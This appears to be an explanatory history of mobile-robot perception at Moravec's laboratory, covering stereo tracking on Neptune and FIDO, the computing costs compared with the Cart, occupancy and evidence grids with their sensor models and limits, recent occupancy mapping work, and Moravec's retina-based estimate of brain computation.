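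### The run of 24 June 1984

To measure what each constraint contributed, Thorpe, Matthies and Moravec drove Neptune with their best settings, saved the pictures and predicted positions, and reran the program on this data with different constraints. In the run they analysed most closely, on 24 June 1984, they put one large obstacle 2 metres in front of the cameras and set the destination behind it, which forced Neptune to make the sharpest turns the program allowed. They compared the program's estimate of the final position with one they measured by hand.

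The epipolar line was the most helpful constraint. Turning it off considerably reduced the number of features tracked and the accuracy of the motion estimates. No single constraint decided whether a run succeeded or failed badly. The final position was not always a good measure of a run's success. A rerun with only the far limit seemed to do well because two completely wrong motion estimates nearly cancelled out.

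Vision never measured the distance travelled as well as dead reckoning, which calculates position from the motor commands. In the best runs, vision measured turns better than dead reckoning did, but the distance it calculated was still always too short, by about 20 percent. Matthies later described other experiments in which the robot's estimated position was off by about half a metre after a 6-metre course.

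The three researchers suspected a small error in the camera calibration and a bias in how the program converted pixels into distances. Calibration seems the more likely cause, because in Matthies's simulations with pictures rounded to whole pixels, the average forward move came out only about 0.1 percent short. But if two cameras half a metre apart, each with a 53-degree view 512 pixels wide, both point a third of a degree further outwards than the program assumes, a feature 5 metres ahead shifts by 57 pixels between the two images instead of 51. A small move towards it then appears about 20 percent too short.

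The constraints could also make wrong matches harder to detect. If the program uses all its geometric knowledge to narrow the search, it has none left to check the match it finds, and a wrong match inside a small window looks as plausible as a correct one.

### Matthies's model of uncertainty

Moravec's program had described the uncertainty of each feature's position with a single number. Matthies argued that this left out the shape of the uncertainty. Two cameras measure a feature's direction much more accurately than its distance, so the region where the feature might be is long and thin, and points towards the robot.

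For a feature straight ahead at distance *Z*, with cameras a distance *B* apart, a focal length of *f* pixels and a typical error of one pixel in each picture, the uncertainties are

*along the line of sight = √2 Z² ÷ (f B)*

*across the line of sight = Z ÷ (√2 f)*

The first is 2*Z* ÷ *B* times the second. For the same pair of cameras, this gives

| Distance | Uncertainty along the line of sight | Uncertainty across it | Ratio |
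|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 2.2 centimetres | 0.3 centimetres | 8 |
| 5 metres | 14 centimetres | 0.7 centimetres | 20 |
| 10 metres | 55 centimetres | 1.4 centimetres | 40 |

A single weight based on the error in distance almost ignores a feature 10 metres away, although the feature shows very accurately how far the robot has turned. Matthies instead gave each feature a covariance matrix, a table of nine numbers that records how uncertain its position is in each direction. If the robot moves without turning, the best estimate of the shift in the features' coordinates is

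*t = (Σ Wᵢ)⁻¹ Σ Wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)*

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the positions of feature *i* before and after the move, and *Wᵢ* is the inverse of their combined covariance matrix. If the robot also turns, no such direct formula was available. Matthies's program started from the answer with single weights and refined it over several rounds.

He compared single weights with matrices in 5,000 simulated moves for each setting. The robot rolled forward 1 metre while tracking features 2 to 10 metres away. With 20 features, the matrices reduced the typical sideways error from 3.5 to 0.4 percent of the distance travelled, and the forward error from 1.9 to 0.4 percent. The error in the angle fell about tenfold, to 0.03 degrees. After 10 metres of simulated travel, the typical error in total distance was 1.6 centimetres with matrices and 4.4 centimetres with single weights.

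The improvement needed little extra computing because the few dozen matrices involved were small. But the simulations contained no false matches or calibration errors, the main problems with real pictures. In the abstract of its report, the Mobile Robot Laboratory announced a tenfold gain in navigational accuracy. The only gains of that size in its stereo papers are Matthies's simulated ones, and his next step was to try the method on real images.

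### Fewer instructions per step

Moravec and Elfes (1984) wrote in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* that the laboratory's fastest stereo system took 30 to 60 seconds per one-metre step on a 1 MIPS machine. The Cart had needed 10 to 15 minutes on a KL-10, which ran at 1.8 MIPS by Bell and colleagues' figures. Since the newer system ran on a slower processor, the gain in speed must have come from something other than the processor.

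A KL-10 could execute 1.1 to 1.6 billion instructions in the Cart's 10 to 15 minutes. The Cart spent about a third of that time capturing pictures, which leaves 720 million to 1.08 billion instructions for the rest of its work. FIDO's 30 to 60 seconds allow 30 to 60 million instructions, so FIDO seems to have needed 12 to 36 times fewer than the Cart used for that work.

This comparison overstates FIDO's speed advantage, because the Cart's figure is elapsed time and FIDO's appears to be processor time. According to the Mobile Robot Laboratory, a FIDO step took about 35 seconds of processor time on the VAX but three to four minutes of elapsed time. Other comparisons give much smaller ratios.

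| Basis of comparison | Cart | FIDO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10–15 minutes | 3–4 minutes | 2.5–5 |
| Instructions possible in the elapsed time, without the Cart's picture capture | 720–1,080 million | 180–240 million | 3–6 |
| The same for the Cart, but only processor time for FIDO | 720–1,080 million | 30–60 million | 12–36 |
| Instructions in the main routines, without picture handling | 27–63 million | 18 million | 1.5–3.5 |

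The last row uses the 15 to 35 seconds that the Cart's known routines would have taken and the researchers' estimate that FIDO would have needed 18 seconds per step without handling pictures. The second row may understate the gain if the VAX was busier than the KL-10.

A gain of three to six times seems the best estimate, and using two pictures instead of nine could account for nearly all of it. The Cart's program searched for each known feature nine times per step, once after the move and eight times for slider stereo, while FIDO searched twice. FIDO therefore had 4.5 times fewer searches to make and pictures to store and process. The method also depended on equipment, because FIDO had a second camera instead of a slider.

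The length of a step is also uncertain. Thorpe wrote that the robot moved about half a metre at a time, and Clune and colleagues also gave half a metre. If they were right, the gain per metre was only half as large. However, Moravec wrote in 1985 that Neptune could cross a room in under an hour, five times faster than the Cart, which fits metre-long steps better.

Careful coding also sped up the correlator. A straightforward version took 140 milliseconds per call on the VAX, and the final version took 4 to 5. It kept running totals as the window moved, looked up squares in a table and held the most frequently used variables in the processor's registers. But Moravec had made the Cart's correlator just as efficient, so this thirtyfold speedup probably did more to keep FIDO even with the Cart than to put it ahead.

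After this work, the routine that unpacked pictures from storage used the most processor time. Handling pictures took nearly half of FIDO's 35 seconds. This makes it more plausible that the Cart's program, which had nine pictures and little memory, also spent much of its unexplained time handling them.

### Array processors and parallel programs

Thorpe, Matthies and Moravec estimated that FIDO would have to finish a step in about 1 second to run in real time, about 30 times faster than it did. They could not afford a 30 MIPS computer. They thought a 160 MIPS array processor could provide the full speedup, because about 90 percent of the running time was spent on operations that suited it. But by that figure, the other 10 percent would still take 3.5 seconds, so even an infinitely fast array processor would have made FIDO only ten times as fast. The laboratory tried several times to get an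 array processor and was still planning to add one in August 1985.

The researchers also tried dividing the work among several VAXes. A master program planned the route, calculated the motion, and sent pictures and features to worker programs. Sending pictures over the network took so long that it overwhelmed the system. The researchers then ran the master and workers on a single VAX to find out how evenly the work could be divided.

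| Version | Processor time for a 28-step run |
|---|---|
| Original program | 978 seconds |
| Master and one worker | 210 + 628 seconds |
| Master and five workers | 234 seconds + about 400 for each worker |

The five workers shared the work almost equally, but the programs together used more than twice as much processor time as the original, partly because each worker made its own reduced copies of the pictures. The researchers estimated that with shared memory, better cameras and no communication overhead, the master would need about 3 seconds per step and each worker 2.5. They concluded that a five- to tenfold speedup was possible, but they lacked the hardware to show it.

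FIDO eventually ran on Warp, a parallel machine that Carnegie Mellon had designed. Its ten processing cells could together do 100 million arithmetic operations a second, as many as the array processor Moravec had wanted in 1983. Clune and colleagues timed the program on a VAX, a Sun 3 workstation, and a Sun 3 with Warp attached.

| Work in one step | VAX | Sun 3 | Sun 3 with Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
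| Making reduced copies | 4.8 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Matching known features | 20.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Choosing and matching new features | 9.9 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Updating the map and planning | 3.2 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Calculating distances | none given | 0.4 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Total | 39 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

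Moravec had expected an array processor to speed up low-level vision nearly a hundredfold. Compared with the Sun 3, Warp sped up choosing and matching features by less than a factor of three, and the whole program by less than a factor of two. It cut the interest operator's time from 1 second to 0.1, but sorting the results took another 0.4 seconds on a slower processor. Preparing data for Warp and starting it up used much of the time saved elsewhere. Clune and colleagues wrote that the most sudden improvement in FIDO's history came when a Sun 3 replaced a Sun 2, an ordinary upgrade that required no redesign of the program.

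By 1987 FIDO could drive a robot continuously in real time at 10 centimetres a second, less than half of Neptune's normal speed. The program also did less computation by then, because Jill Crisman had removed the part that worked out the robot's motion from pictures. She had adapted FIDO for the Terregator, a large outdoor robot that moved accurately enough not to need that part.

Clune and colleagues attributed about a tenfold speedup since the Cart to better sensors and motor control, and another tenfold speedup to additional constraints. The time per step had fallen by a factor of about 190, so these estimates would leave less than a factor of two for faster computers and everything else. That is probably too little, because the Sun 3 and Warp together ran FIDO about eight times as fast as the VAX did.

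## Occupancy grids and what they cost to compute

FIDO and the Cart's program both located objects from a few dozen features at each stop. Moravec's laboratory began building a different kind of map in 1983, when it took a contract from Denning Mobile Robotics, a small company whose robots carried cheap sonar sensors made by Polaroid. These sensors measured distance but gave only a rough direction, so they couldn't pinpoint features.

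Moravec and his colleague Alberto Elfes therefore mapped places instead of objects. They divided the floor into small square cells and recorded the evidence that each one was empty or occupied. They first called this map an occupancy grid. *Robot Evidence Grids* (Martin and Moravec, 1996) uses the laboratory's later name, "evidence grid", and "certainty grid" means the same thing.

### A distance spread over 30 degrees

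A Polaroid sensor sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo from the nearest object within a cone about 30 degrees wide. Moravec and Elfes found the distances accurate to about 1 percent over a range of 0.9 to 35 feet. But at 10 feet the beam is more than 5 feet wide, and the echo could have come from anywhere across it. Neptune carried a ring of 24 sensors, 15 degrees apart, so neighbouring beams overlapped by half.

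Each reading supports two conclusions. There is an object somewhere on the arc at the measured distance, and the area between the sensor and the arc is probably empty, since anything there would have returned an earlier echo. Moravec and Elfes expressed both as numbers between 0 and 1. For a point at distance *d* from the sensor and at an angle *θ* from the middle of the beam, they used

*empty evidence = [1 − ((d − Rₘᵢₙ) ÷ (R − ε − Rₘᵢₙ))²] × [1 − (2θ ÷ ω)²]*

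*occupied evidence = [1 − ((d − R) ÷ ε)²] × [1 − (2θ ÷ ω)²]*

Here *R* is the measured distance, *Rₘᵢₙ* the shortest distance the sensor can measure, *ε* the expected error and *ω* the width of the beam. The first formula applies to points nearer than *R − ε*, and the second to points within *ε* of *R*. The evidence for emptiness is strongest near the sensor and falls to zero at the arc. Both kinds of evidence weaken towards the edges of the beam.

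### Two readings and five cells

The program of 1984 kept two totals for each cell, *Emp* and *Occ*, which both started at zero. It first combined the empty evidence from all the readings. For reading *k* the rule was

*Emp = Emp + Empₖ − Emp × Empₖ*

Two readings of 0.5 therefore give 0.75, and the total can never exceed 1. Occupied evidence needed more steps, because a reading implies that the whole area in front of the arc is empty but only that some point on the arc is occupied. For each reading, the program reduced the occupied evidence wherever other readings had found empty space, scaled what was left so that it added up to 1, and only then added it to the map:

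*Occₖ = Occₖ × (1 − Emp)*

*Occₖ = Occₖ ÷ (sum of Occₖ over all cells)*

*Occ = Occ + Occₖ − Occ × Occₖ*

Suppose five cells, A to E, lie in a row and are each 1 foot wide. One sensor faces C from 10 feet away and measures 10 feet. A second sensor is in line with the row, 4 feet from A, and measures 7 feet, which is the distance to D. Seen from the first sensor, neighbouring cells are a little under 6 degrees apart. For simplicity, this example rounds the spacing to 6 degrees, which puts A and E 12 degrees from the middle of the beam, and treats all five cells as lying on the arc. If the shortest measurable distance is 1 foot and *ε* is small enough to ignore, the rules give these values.

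| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied evidence, first reading | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| The same, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Empty evidence, second reading | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| First reading's occupied evidence, reduced and scaled | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Occupied evidence, both readings | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
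| Final map | −0.75 | −0.56 | −0.31 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

With the first reading alone, C is the most likely place for the object, and B and D are nearly as likely. The second reading makes A and B look empty, which moves some of the first reading's evidence to D. It also adds 0.44 to D, because its arc passes through that cell and the cells on either side of the row. For the final map, the program kept the larger of the two totals and made it negative if it was *Emp*. E keeps a weak positive value because it lies behind D, where the second sensor could not detect anything.

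Moravec and Elfes reported that a few hundred readings were typically enough to map a thousand square feet and place objects to within a foot, using less than a second of computer time. That speed is plausible for a VAX. A 10-foot reading covers about 100 six-inch cells, so 300 readings require about 30,000 cell updates. A 1 MIPS machine can execute about 33 instructions per update and still finish in a second.

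### Matching two maps

A robot that returns to a place can work out its position by comparing a new map with an old one. Moravec and Elfes tried different displacements and rotations of one map. For each, they multiplied the values of overlapping cells and added up the products. Occupied cells have positive values and empty cells negative ones, so the sum increases where two overlapping cells are both occupied or both empty, and decreases where one is occupied and the other empty. Unknown cells have a value of zero and don't affect the sum.

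If a map is *n* cells wide, each trial takes about *n*² multiplications. With about *n* values to try for each of two directions and for the rotation, there are about *n*³ trials and on the order of *n*⁵ multiplications in total. For *n* = 50, this took a good part of an hour on the VAX.

Their first improvement was to use only the occupied cells. These mostly lie along walls and the edges of objects, so a map has only about *n* of them, and the computation falls to order *n*⁴. The second was a coarse-to-fine search through smaller copies of the maps, like the one in the Cart's correlator. At each size the program tried three shifts along each axis and three rotations, or 27 combinations. Each cell in a smaller copy took the highest of four values rather than their average, so that occupied cells did not disappear.

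| Method | Approximate products for *n* = 50 | Time on the VAX |
|---|---|---|
| All cells, all positions | 312 million | a good part of an hour |
| Occupied cells, all positions | 12.5 million | a few minutes |
| Occupied cells, coarse to fine | 5,000 | under a second |

If each map has 50 occupied cells and the program counts those of both maps, the final method needs about 60,000 times fewer products than the first. The speedup was smaller because the program also had to transform the coordinates of each occupied cell.

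Matching also failed at first because the bands of occupied cells were narrow. In two maps of the same room they could be several cells apart, so they did not overlap even at the correct position. Moravec and Elfes solved this by blurring one map, by about two feet if it came from 100 readings and one foot if it came from 200. The program could then match maps of about 3,000 cells in one second, to within six inches and three degrees.

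### Neptune and the Denning robots

In the 1984 trials, Neptune stopped about every metre, took new sonar readings, added them to one growing map and planned its next move with Thorpe's path planner. It tracked its position by dead reckoning and did not yet use map matching. Moravec and Elfes reported that it drove the length of their cluttered 30-by-15-foot laboratory using less than a minute of computer time. Stereo would have taken about 5 to 9 minutes over the same distance, at the 30 to 60 seconds per metre they gave for it.

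They wrote that sonar maps were denser than the laboratory's stereo maps and took about a tenth of the computing. Much of this saving came from the sensor rather than the grid, because a sonar reading is already a distance, whereas a stereo program has to calculate distance from two pictures. Sonar also mapped less of the room, because the program reduced everything to a single horizontal plane at the height of the sensor ring.

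The grid probably contributed more to the reliability. *Robot Evidence Grids* reports that the feature-based programs failed about every 100 metres, when several wrong matches happened to agree well enough to pass the geometric checks, and that the first grid program crossed the room every time. In *Learning Sensor Models for Evidence Grids*, Moravec and Blackwell (1991) wrote that the older programs completed 30-metre courses about three times in four, while the grid program had "a vanishingly small failure rate". Neither paper gives the number of runs the grid program made. The success rate for the older programs also seems too high, given the Cart's record in 1979.

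In *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots*, Moravec (1988) described longer tests in which Denning's robots circled long routes for hours, even with people milling around them. At important intersections the robots stopped for three seconds to build a map and three more to match it with a stored one, then corrected their position. *Robot Evidence Grids* describes a matching program from 1986 that took three seconds to compare maps of 32 by 32 cells on an 8 MHz Motorola 68000, the type of processor in the first Macintosh. Grid maps were therefore practical on a small, cheap computer as long as they had only about a thousand cells.

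Moravec recognised in 1988 that the Cart's program had already contained a small grid, the 1,000-cell histogram of distances in slider stereo. He called this the program's most error-tolerant step, but later steps lost that tolerance by treating the highest peak as the feature's position. He admitted that his laboratory had adopted grids reluctantly each time. He thought this reluctance might have come from the days when computer memories could not easily hold thousands or millions of cells, and formulas for lines and surfaces seemed more elegant.

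### One number per cell

The rules of 1984 worked, but Moravec and Elfes had invented them without a theory of how to combine evidence. They and others later based the method on Bayes' theorem, which shows how new information should change a probability. *Occupancy Grids*, a 1990 conference paper (reissued as Elfes, 2013), stored only one number for each cell, the probability that it was occupied. Ken Stewart of MIT and Woods Hole, who was mapping the sea floor, developed an early version of this one-number method.

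According to Elfes, a reading from a perfect sensor gives cells nearer than the measured distance a probability of 0 of being occupied, and the cell at that distance a probability of 1. Cells beyond it stay at 1/2, because the reading gives no information about them. A real sensor makes errors, so each reading shifts the probabilities only part of the way towards these values.

The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a cell is occupied divided by the probability that it is empty. Bayes' theorem then becomes

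*new odds = old odds × p(reading if occupied) ÷ p(reading if empty)*

If a reading is twice as likely when the cell is occupied as when it is empty, it doubles the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

*new log-odds = old log-odds + log [p(reading if occupied) ÷ p(reading if empty)]*

The program can calculate the last term in advance for every possible reading and every position in the beam, and store the results in a table called the sensor model. Moravec and Blackwell stored the logarithms as eight-bit integers, on a scale where doubling the odds adds 4. The table below follows one cell that starts with no evidence either way.

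| Reading | Effect on the odds | Added | Total | Probability of being occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 50% |
| First | doubles them | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| Second | multiplies them by 4 | 8 | 12 | 89% |
| Third | halves them | −4 | 8 | 80% |

In principle, an update takes one addition per cell. Moravec and Blackwell's program used three additions and a check of the map's boundaries. The order of the readings doesn't matter, and neither does the kind of sensor, so a program can combine a sonar map and a stereo map by adding them cell by cell. Elfes and Matthies did this with data from Neptune. In one of their maps, stereo missed the left edge of a barrel because the edge had little contrast with the background, but sonar detected it. Elsewhere, stereo correctly cleared an area that sonar had marked as occupied.

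### What the independence assumption gets wrong

The method needs so little computation because it treats each cell separately. A map of *m* by *m* cells has 2 to the power of *m*² possible arrangements of empty and occupied cells, and an exact calculation would need a probability for each one. Even a 10 by 10 map has about 10³⁰. Elfes avoided this by assuming that the cells are independent, meaning that the state of one has no bearing on another. He argued that there is generally no causal relation between cells, that the maps were good enough for their purpose, and that the simpler model made perception fast. He conceded that recovering precise shapes required a more complex model.

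The assumption that cells are independent is false in several ways. Walls and furniture extend over many cells, so a cell next to an occupied one is more likely to be occupied. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) calls the independence of cells "clearly incorrect" and the further assumption that they remain independent once the readings are known "ridiculous". For example, if one cell on a sonar arc is occupied, it explains the echo, so the other cells on the arc are less likely to be occupied. Suppose the arc crosses ten cells, each with even odds of being occupied, and the program doubles the odds for each. Each cell then has a 67 percent probability of being occupied, which implies six or seven occupied cells on average, although a single object could have caused the echo.

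The 1984 rules dealt with part of this problem by scaling the occupied evidence from each reading so that it added up to 1. Switching to one number per cell removed that step, but *Robot Evidence Grids* reports no significant difference in performance. A likely reason is that readings from other positions soon mark most of the wrong cells as empty.

Nearer cells can also hide a cell from the sensor. *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) gives the example of a wall between the two, in which case the cell's state can't determine what the sensor measures. Elfes allowed for this by averaging over all the ways the other cells could be filled, but he gave each of those cells an even chance of being occupied, even if the map already contained a wall.

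In 1988 Moravec and his colleague Dong Woo Cho developed a method that used the existing map to interpret each new reading. Its running time originally grew with the cube of the number of cells in the beam. They reduced this with some algebra, but the method still took more computing than the earlier one, and in early tests its maps were slightly worse. So the earlier method's simpler assumption seems to have done little harm in ordinary rooms. Cho and another researcher, Lim, later extended the new method and got much better results among smooth, reflective surfaces.

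The update rule also assumes that errors in different readings are independent. This assumption is more dangerous because it can lead the program to assign a high probability to something false. If a smooth wall deflects the sound, a robot can take the same false reading ten times. These errors have one cause, but if each reading halves the odds that a cell is occupied, the program ends up with odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the wall isn't there.

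Later researchers have restored some of the missing connections between cells. *Object-Oriented Grid Mapping in Dynamic Environments* (2023) adds variables that link cells belonging to the same object, so a reading of one part also affects the others. Given these links, the program can still calculate each cell separately.

### The smooth hallway

Moravec and Blackwell encountered the problem of shared errors just outside their office. They drove Uranus down a hallway 4 feet wide with smooth painted walls and collected 648 sonar readings over 28 feet. In about seven of every eight readings, the sound hit a wall at a glancing angle and bounced off as light does from a mirror, which gave a false distance. The sensor model that had worked in the cluttered laboratory produced a useless map.

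They could not work out a better model by hand, so they wrote a program to search for one. They described the beam with a formula that had nine adjustable numbers, such as its width and the strength of its evidence for empty space. For each combination of settings, the program built a map from the hallway data and scored it against a map that people had measured by hand. A perfect map would have scored 578 and a completely uncertain one zero. The best settings scored about 424, which was good enough for most navigation. The hallway map was 64 by 32 cells (Moravec 1998, *2D sonar occupancy grid*).

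The learned model worked mostly by giving each reading less weight. When Moravec and Blackwell applied it to a simulated version of their laboratory, places far from the robot's path stayed uncertain, but the map contained fewer false objects. The lower weight made shared errors less likely to overwhelm the correct evidence, although the errors were still not independent.

The search took several weeks on a workstation, but the finished model needed no more computing to use than the old one. A better search method later cut the time to hours. A search over 21 adjustable numbers used more computing and raised the score to 551, but it did not necessarily produce a better map. The program had learned to fill in areas that the sensors could not reach. It could mark cells there as occupied or empty without changing the score, because cells that were unknown in the hand-measured map were not counted.

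### From thousands of cells to millions

By 1990, grid programs with learned sensor models could map and navigate in real time on workstations. Moravec's slide *Fast, good 2D navigation (20 MIPS)* gives a failure rate of about one per 1,000 metres. The feature-based programs ran on about 1 MIPS and failed about every 100 metres, so the grid programs went ten times as far between failures with 20 times the computing power. Only part of the improvement can have come from faster computers, since the first grid programs were already more reliable than stereo on the same VAX.

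One failure every 1,000 metres was still too many for a commercial robot, which would cover that distance in 33 minutes at half a metre per second. In *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids*, Moravec (1996) wrote that customers would expect months of operation without getting lost. He believed the solution was to map in three dimensions. A flat map combines everything at a given spot, so it can't distinguish a table leg from an overhanging tabletop. He therefore saw little point in making a flat map's cells smaller than about 10 centimetres, whereas a three-dimensional map could benefit from cells of 1 centimetre.

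He expected this to take about a thousand times as much computing, because there would be about a thousand times as many cells and they would need proportionally more sensor data. The actual cell counts are roughly consistent with his estimate.

| Map | Cells | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar map, 1984 | about 3,000 | VAX, 1 MIPS |
| Map for a Denning robot, 1986 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 8 MHz Motorola 68000 |
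| Typical flat map around 1990 | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 1 to 10 MIPS |
| Stewart's underwater map, 1988 | 128 × 128 × 64 = 1,048,576 | Sun workstation |
| Moravec's office map, 1996 | 256 × 256 × 64 = 4,194,304 | Sparc 20, 100 MIPS |

However, a map with a million cells did not always require a very fast computer. Stewart's program built one from about 60,000 sonar readings and could keep up with a sensor that sent one pulse a second. Each reading changes only the cells inside its beam, and his beam was only 7 degrees wide. The number of cells determines how much memory a map needs, but the computing time depends more on how many readings arrive each second and how many cells each one covers. Moravec wanted to use stereo vision, which produces thousands of distances from each pair of pictures.

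In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical year at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer manufacturer, because he expected to need its hardware. After seven months of programming, he had a routine about a hundred times faster than he had anticipated, fast enough to run on an ordinary workstation instead. He described three main ways he had reduced the computation.

| Change | Approximate saving |
|---|---|
| Store each beam as a flat pattern and rotate it around its axis, with the positions of the cells calculated in advance | 10 times |
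| Update only the cone of the beam, not the whole box around it | 4 times |
| Use a compiler that produced faster machine code | 2.5 times |

Together these account for the factor of a hundred. On a 25-MIPS Sparc 2, the routine could add about 4,000 narrow stereo beams or 200 wide sonar beams a second to a grid of 128 by 128 by 128 cells.

### An office in four million cells

Moravec completed the rest of the mapping program in 1996. He and his colleagues photographed one end of an office from 20 positions, using a pair of cameras 15.6 centimetres apart. The grid covered 6 by 6 by 2 metres, with cells about 2.3 centimetres wide and 3.1 centimetres high. In each pair of pictures, an interest operator chose about 2,500 features, compared with about 30 on the Cart. A correlator then searched for each feature along a horizontal line.

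The main difference was that the new program kept up to four possible matches for a feature and weighted each by how likely it was to be correct, while the Cart's motion tracking and FIDO kept only the best match. For each match, the program added two beams of evidence to the grid, one from each camera. Each beam counted as evidence that the cells along it were empty and those at its end were occupied. Wrong matches scattered their evidence, while evidence from correct matches made at different positions added up in the same cells.

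| Step, for one pair of pictures | Time at 100 MIPS |
|---|---|
| Correcting lens distortion | 0.2 seconds |
| Interest operator | 0.1 seconds |
| Correlator | 0.9 seconds |
| Adding evidence to the grid | 0.7 to 2.5 seconds |
| Total | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |

Moravec rounded this to under five seconds and estimated that 500 MIPS would allow about one pair a second, enough for real time. The steps in the table total between 190 and 370 million instructions. In each of the Cart's steps, its computer had time for roughly 0.7 to 1.1 billion instructions, not counting picture capture, and located only about 30 features. Instructions on such different machines are only roughly comparable, but the new program used far fewer for each distance it measured.

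In the finished map, 90,000 cells were occupied, 1.5 million were empty and the rest were unknown. A perspective view showed chairs in enough detail to make out the curve of an armrest, but also scattered occupied cells in the background, caused by mistaken matches. Moravec expected such maps to make navigation very reliable, because two maps with so much detail would hardly ever match in the wrong position. But he had not tested this on a moving robot. He and his colleagues had moved the cameras by hand on a tripod, and the program treated the camera positions as known.

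Once the program was fast, memory became a tighter limit than running time. The grid took up about 8 megabytes, half of the program's memory. Halving the width of the cells would have increased the grid to 64 megabytes but lengthened the running time by only about half. With cells half a centimetre wide, the grid would have needed a gigabyte.

### Occupancy maps in 2025 and 2026

Robots still use occupancy grids to record which parts of their surroundings are clear. In *PASSAGE*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use one on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that steps over, ducks under and squeezes past obstacles. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, supplies points for a three-dimensional grid. The program reduces this grid to three layers of 31 by 61 values, which give the height of supporting surfaces and of anything overhead. Like Elfes, the researchers distinguish unknown cells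 from empty ones, and the robot never treats an unknown cell as free.

The robot carries a compact Nvidia computer, the Jetson AGX Orin, which does all the computing. It refreshes the layers 20 times a second and plans new movements about six times a second while the robot moves. Ma and colleagues tested the system in 50 physical layouts that were new to the robot. In simulated scenes, the robot reached its destination without touching anything 70 percent of the time. This task is much harder than steering Neptune between obstacles on a flat floor.

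Other systems use neural networks to estimate occupancy directly from pictures. These networks learn from many scenes in which the occupied cells are already known, so they don't depend on a hand-written rule for matching features. They can also label each cell with the kind of object it contains. *VEOcc* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that builds such a map indoors from a single camera. The robot does all the processing onboard, but it uses lidar and motion sensors to track its position.

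Cars need maps of much larger areas, and these maps are coarser. *SUG-Occ* (2026) describes a common test for these programs that covers a space 6.4 metres high, extending 51.2 metres ahead of the car and 25.6 metres to each side. *Dr.Occ* (2026) used another test, whose cells are 40 centimetres wide and have about 3,700 times the volume of those in Moravec's office map. Such cells would be too coarse for a humanoid robot in a cluttered room, because humanoids need fine maps at short range, as *Humanoid Occupancy* (2025) notes.

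Even with coarse cells, the networks can run too slowly on a car's onboard hardware. *FALCON* (2026) reports a test on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular task. With a grid of 200 by 200 cells on the ground, the full program took about 1.3 seconds per frame. In that time, a car at 54 kilometres an hour travels almost 20 metres. Reaching ten frames a second would require a smaller grid and a retrained network.

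*Fast-Slow Evolutionary Occupancy Prediction via Controlled Dynamics* (2026) tries to avoid this choice by running two networks. A fast one produces a rough map in time for the car to use it, while a slower one produces a more accurate map that is out of date when it arrives. The program then adjusts the older map for what has changed since and uses it to improve the current one. In tests, the combination was more accurate than the fast network alone and responded much sooner than the slow one.

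## The retina estimate and how it has held up

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid his 1976 estimate for his book *Mind Children* (1988). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, instead of guessing how many operations the visual cortex performs. He chose the retina because physiologists knew roughly what it computes and robot programs performed similar operations on camera images.

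### A thousand MIPS for the retina

In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of other neurons to the ganglion cells, whose million or so long fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treated each fibre as reporting on one small patch of the image. A report signals a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring places (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). He assumed ten reports a second, and put the cost of one such detection in a robot vision program at about 100 instructions. This gives

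*1 million fibres × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS*

Moravec used a rate of ten a second because people can't tell separate pictures apart at higher rates, as Carlsmith (2020) explains in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the research funder Open Philanthropy. Moravec acknowledged in *Mind Children* that people still notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, so the eye must report some changes faster than his rate allows.

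The computer scientist Ralph Merkle published a similar estimate in 1989. Like Moravec, he allowed 100 steps per detection, which he counted as additions, but he assumed that the retina repeats each detection 100 times a second. He therefore estimated that the retina performs 10 billion additions a second, ten times Moravec's figure.

### Where the 100 instructions could have come from

According to Carlsmith, Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions on his experience with robot vision. The figure is reasonable for straightforward code. To compare the middle of a patch with its surroundings, a program might multiply each pixel in a 5 by 5 block by a weight and add up the results. Fetching, multiplying and adding 25 numbers takes 75 instructions, and the program needs more to calculate addresses, control its loop and store the answer.

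The filter in the 1976 essay provides a consistency check. It took the KA-10 at least 153 microseconds per pixel, and the number of instructions this represents depends on which speed one accepts for the machine.

| Speed of the KA-10 | MIPS | Instructions per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | 0.38 | 58 |
| Earnest | 0.65 | 99 |
| Moravec's assumption in 1976 | 1 | 153 |

The later figure of 100 falls within this range. Moravec probably had many other programs in mind by the 1980s, so the agreement doesn't show that he derived the figure from the filter.

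Tighter code could use fewer instructions. The Cart's interest operator took only about nine per pixel. But Moravec later raised his estimate of the instructions needed per detection. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) put a well-coded detection at "a few hundred" instructions and the retina at over 1,000 MIPS. At 300 instructions per detection, the retina would need 3,000 MIPS, but he left his figure for the whole brain almost unchanged.

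### From 10 trillion to 100 trillion

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) repeated his estimates from *Mind Children*. He equated the retina with a billion calculations a second, about the speed of a Cray 2 supercomputer, and the whole brain with ten trillion, or 10 million MIPS, which is 10,000 times the retina's figure. In the 1998 paper, he multiplied the same retina figure by 100,000 to get 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain.

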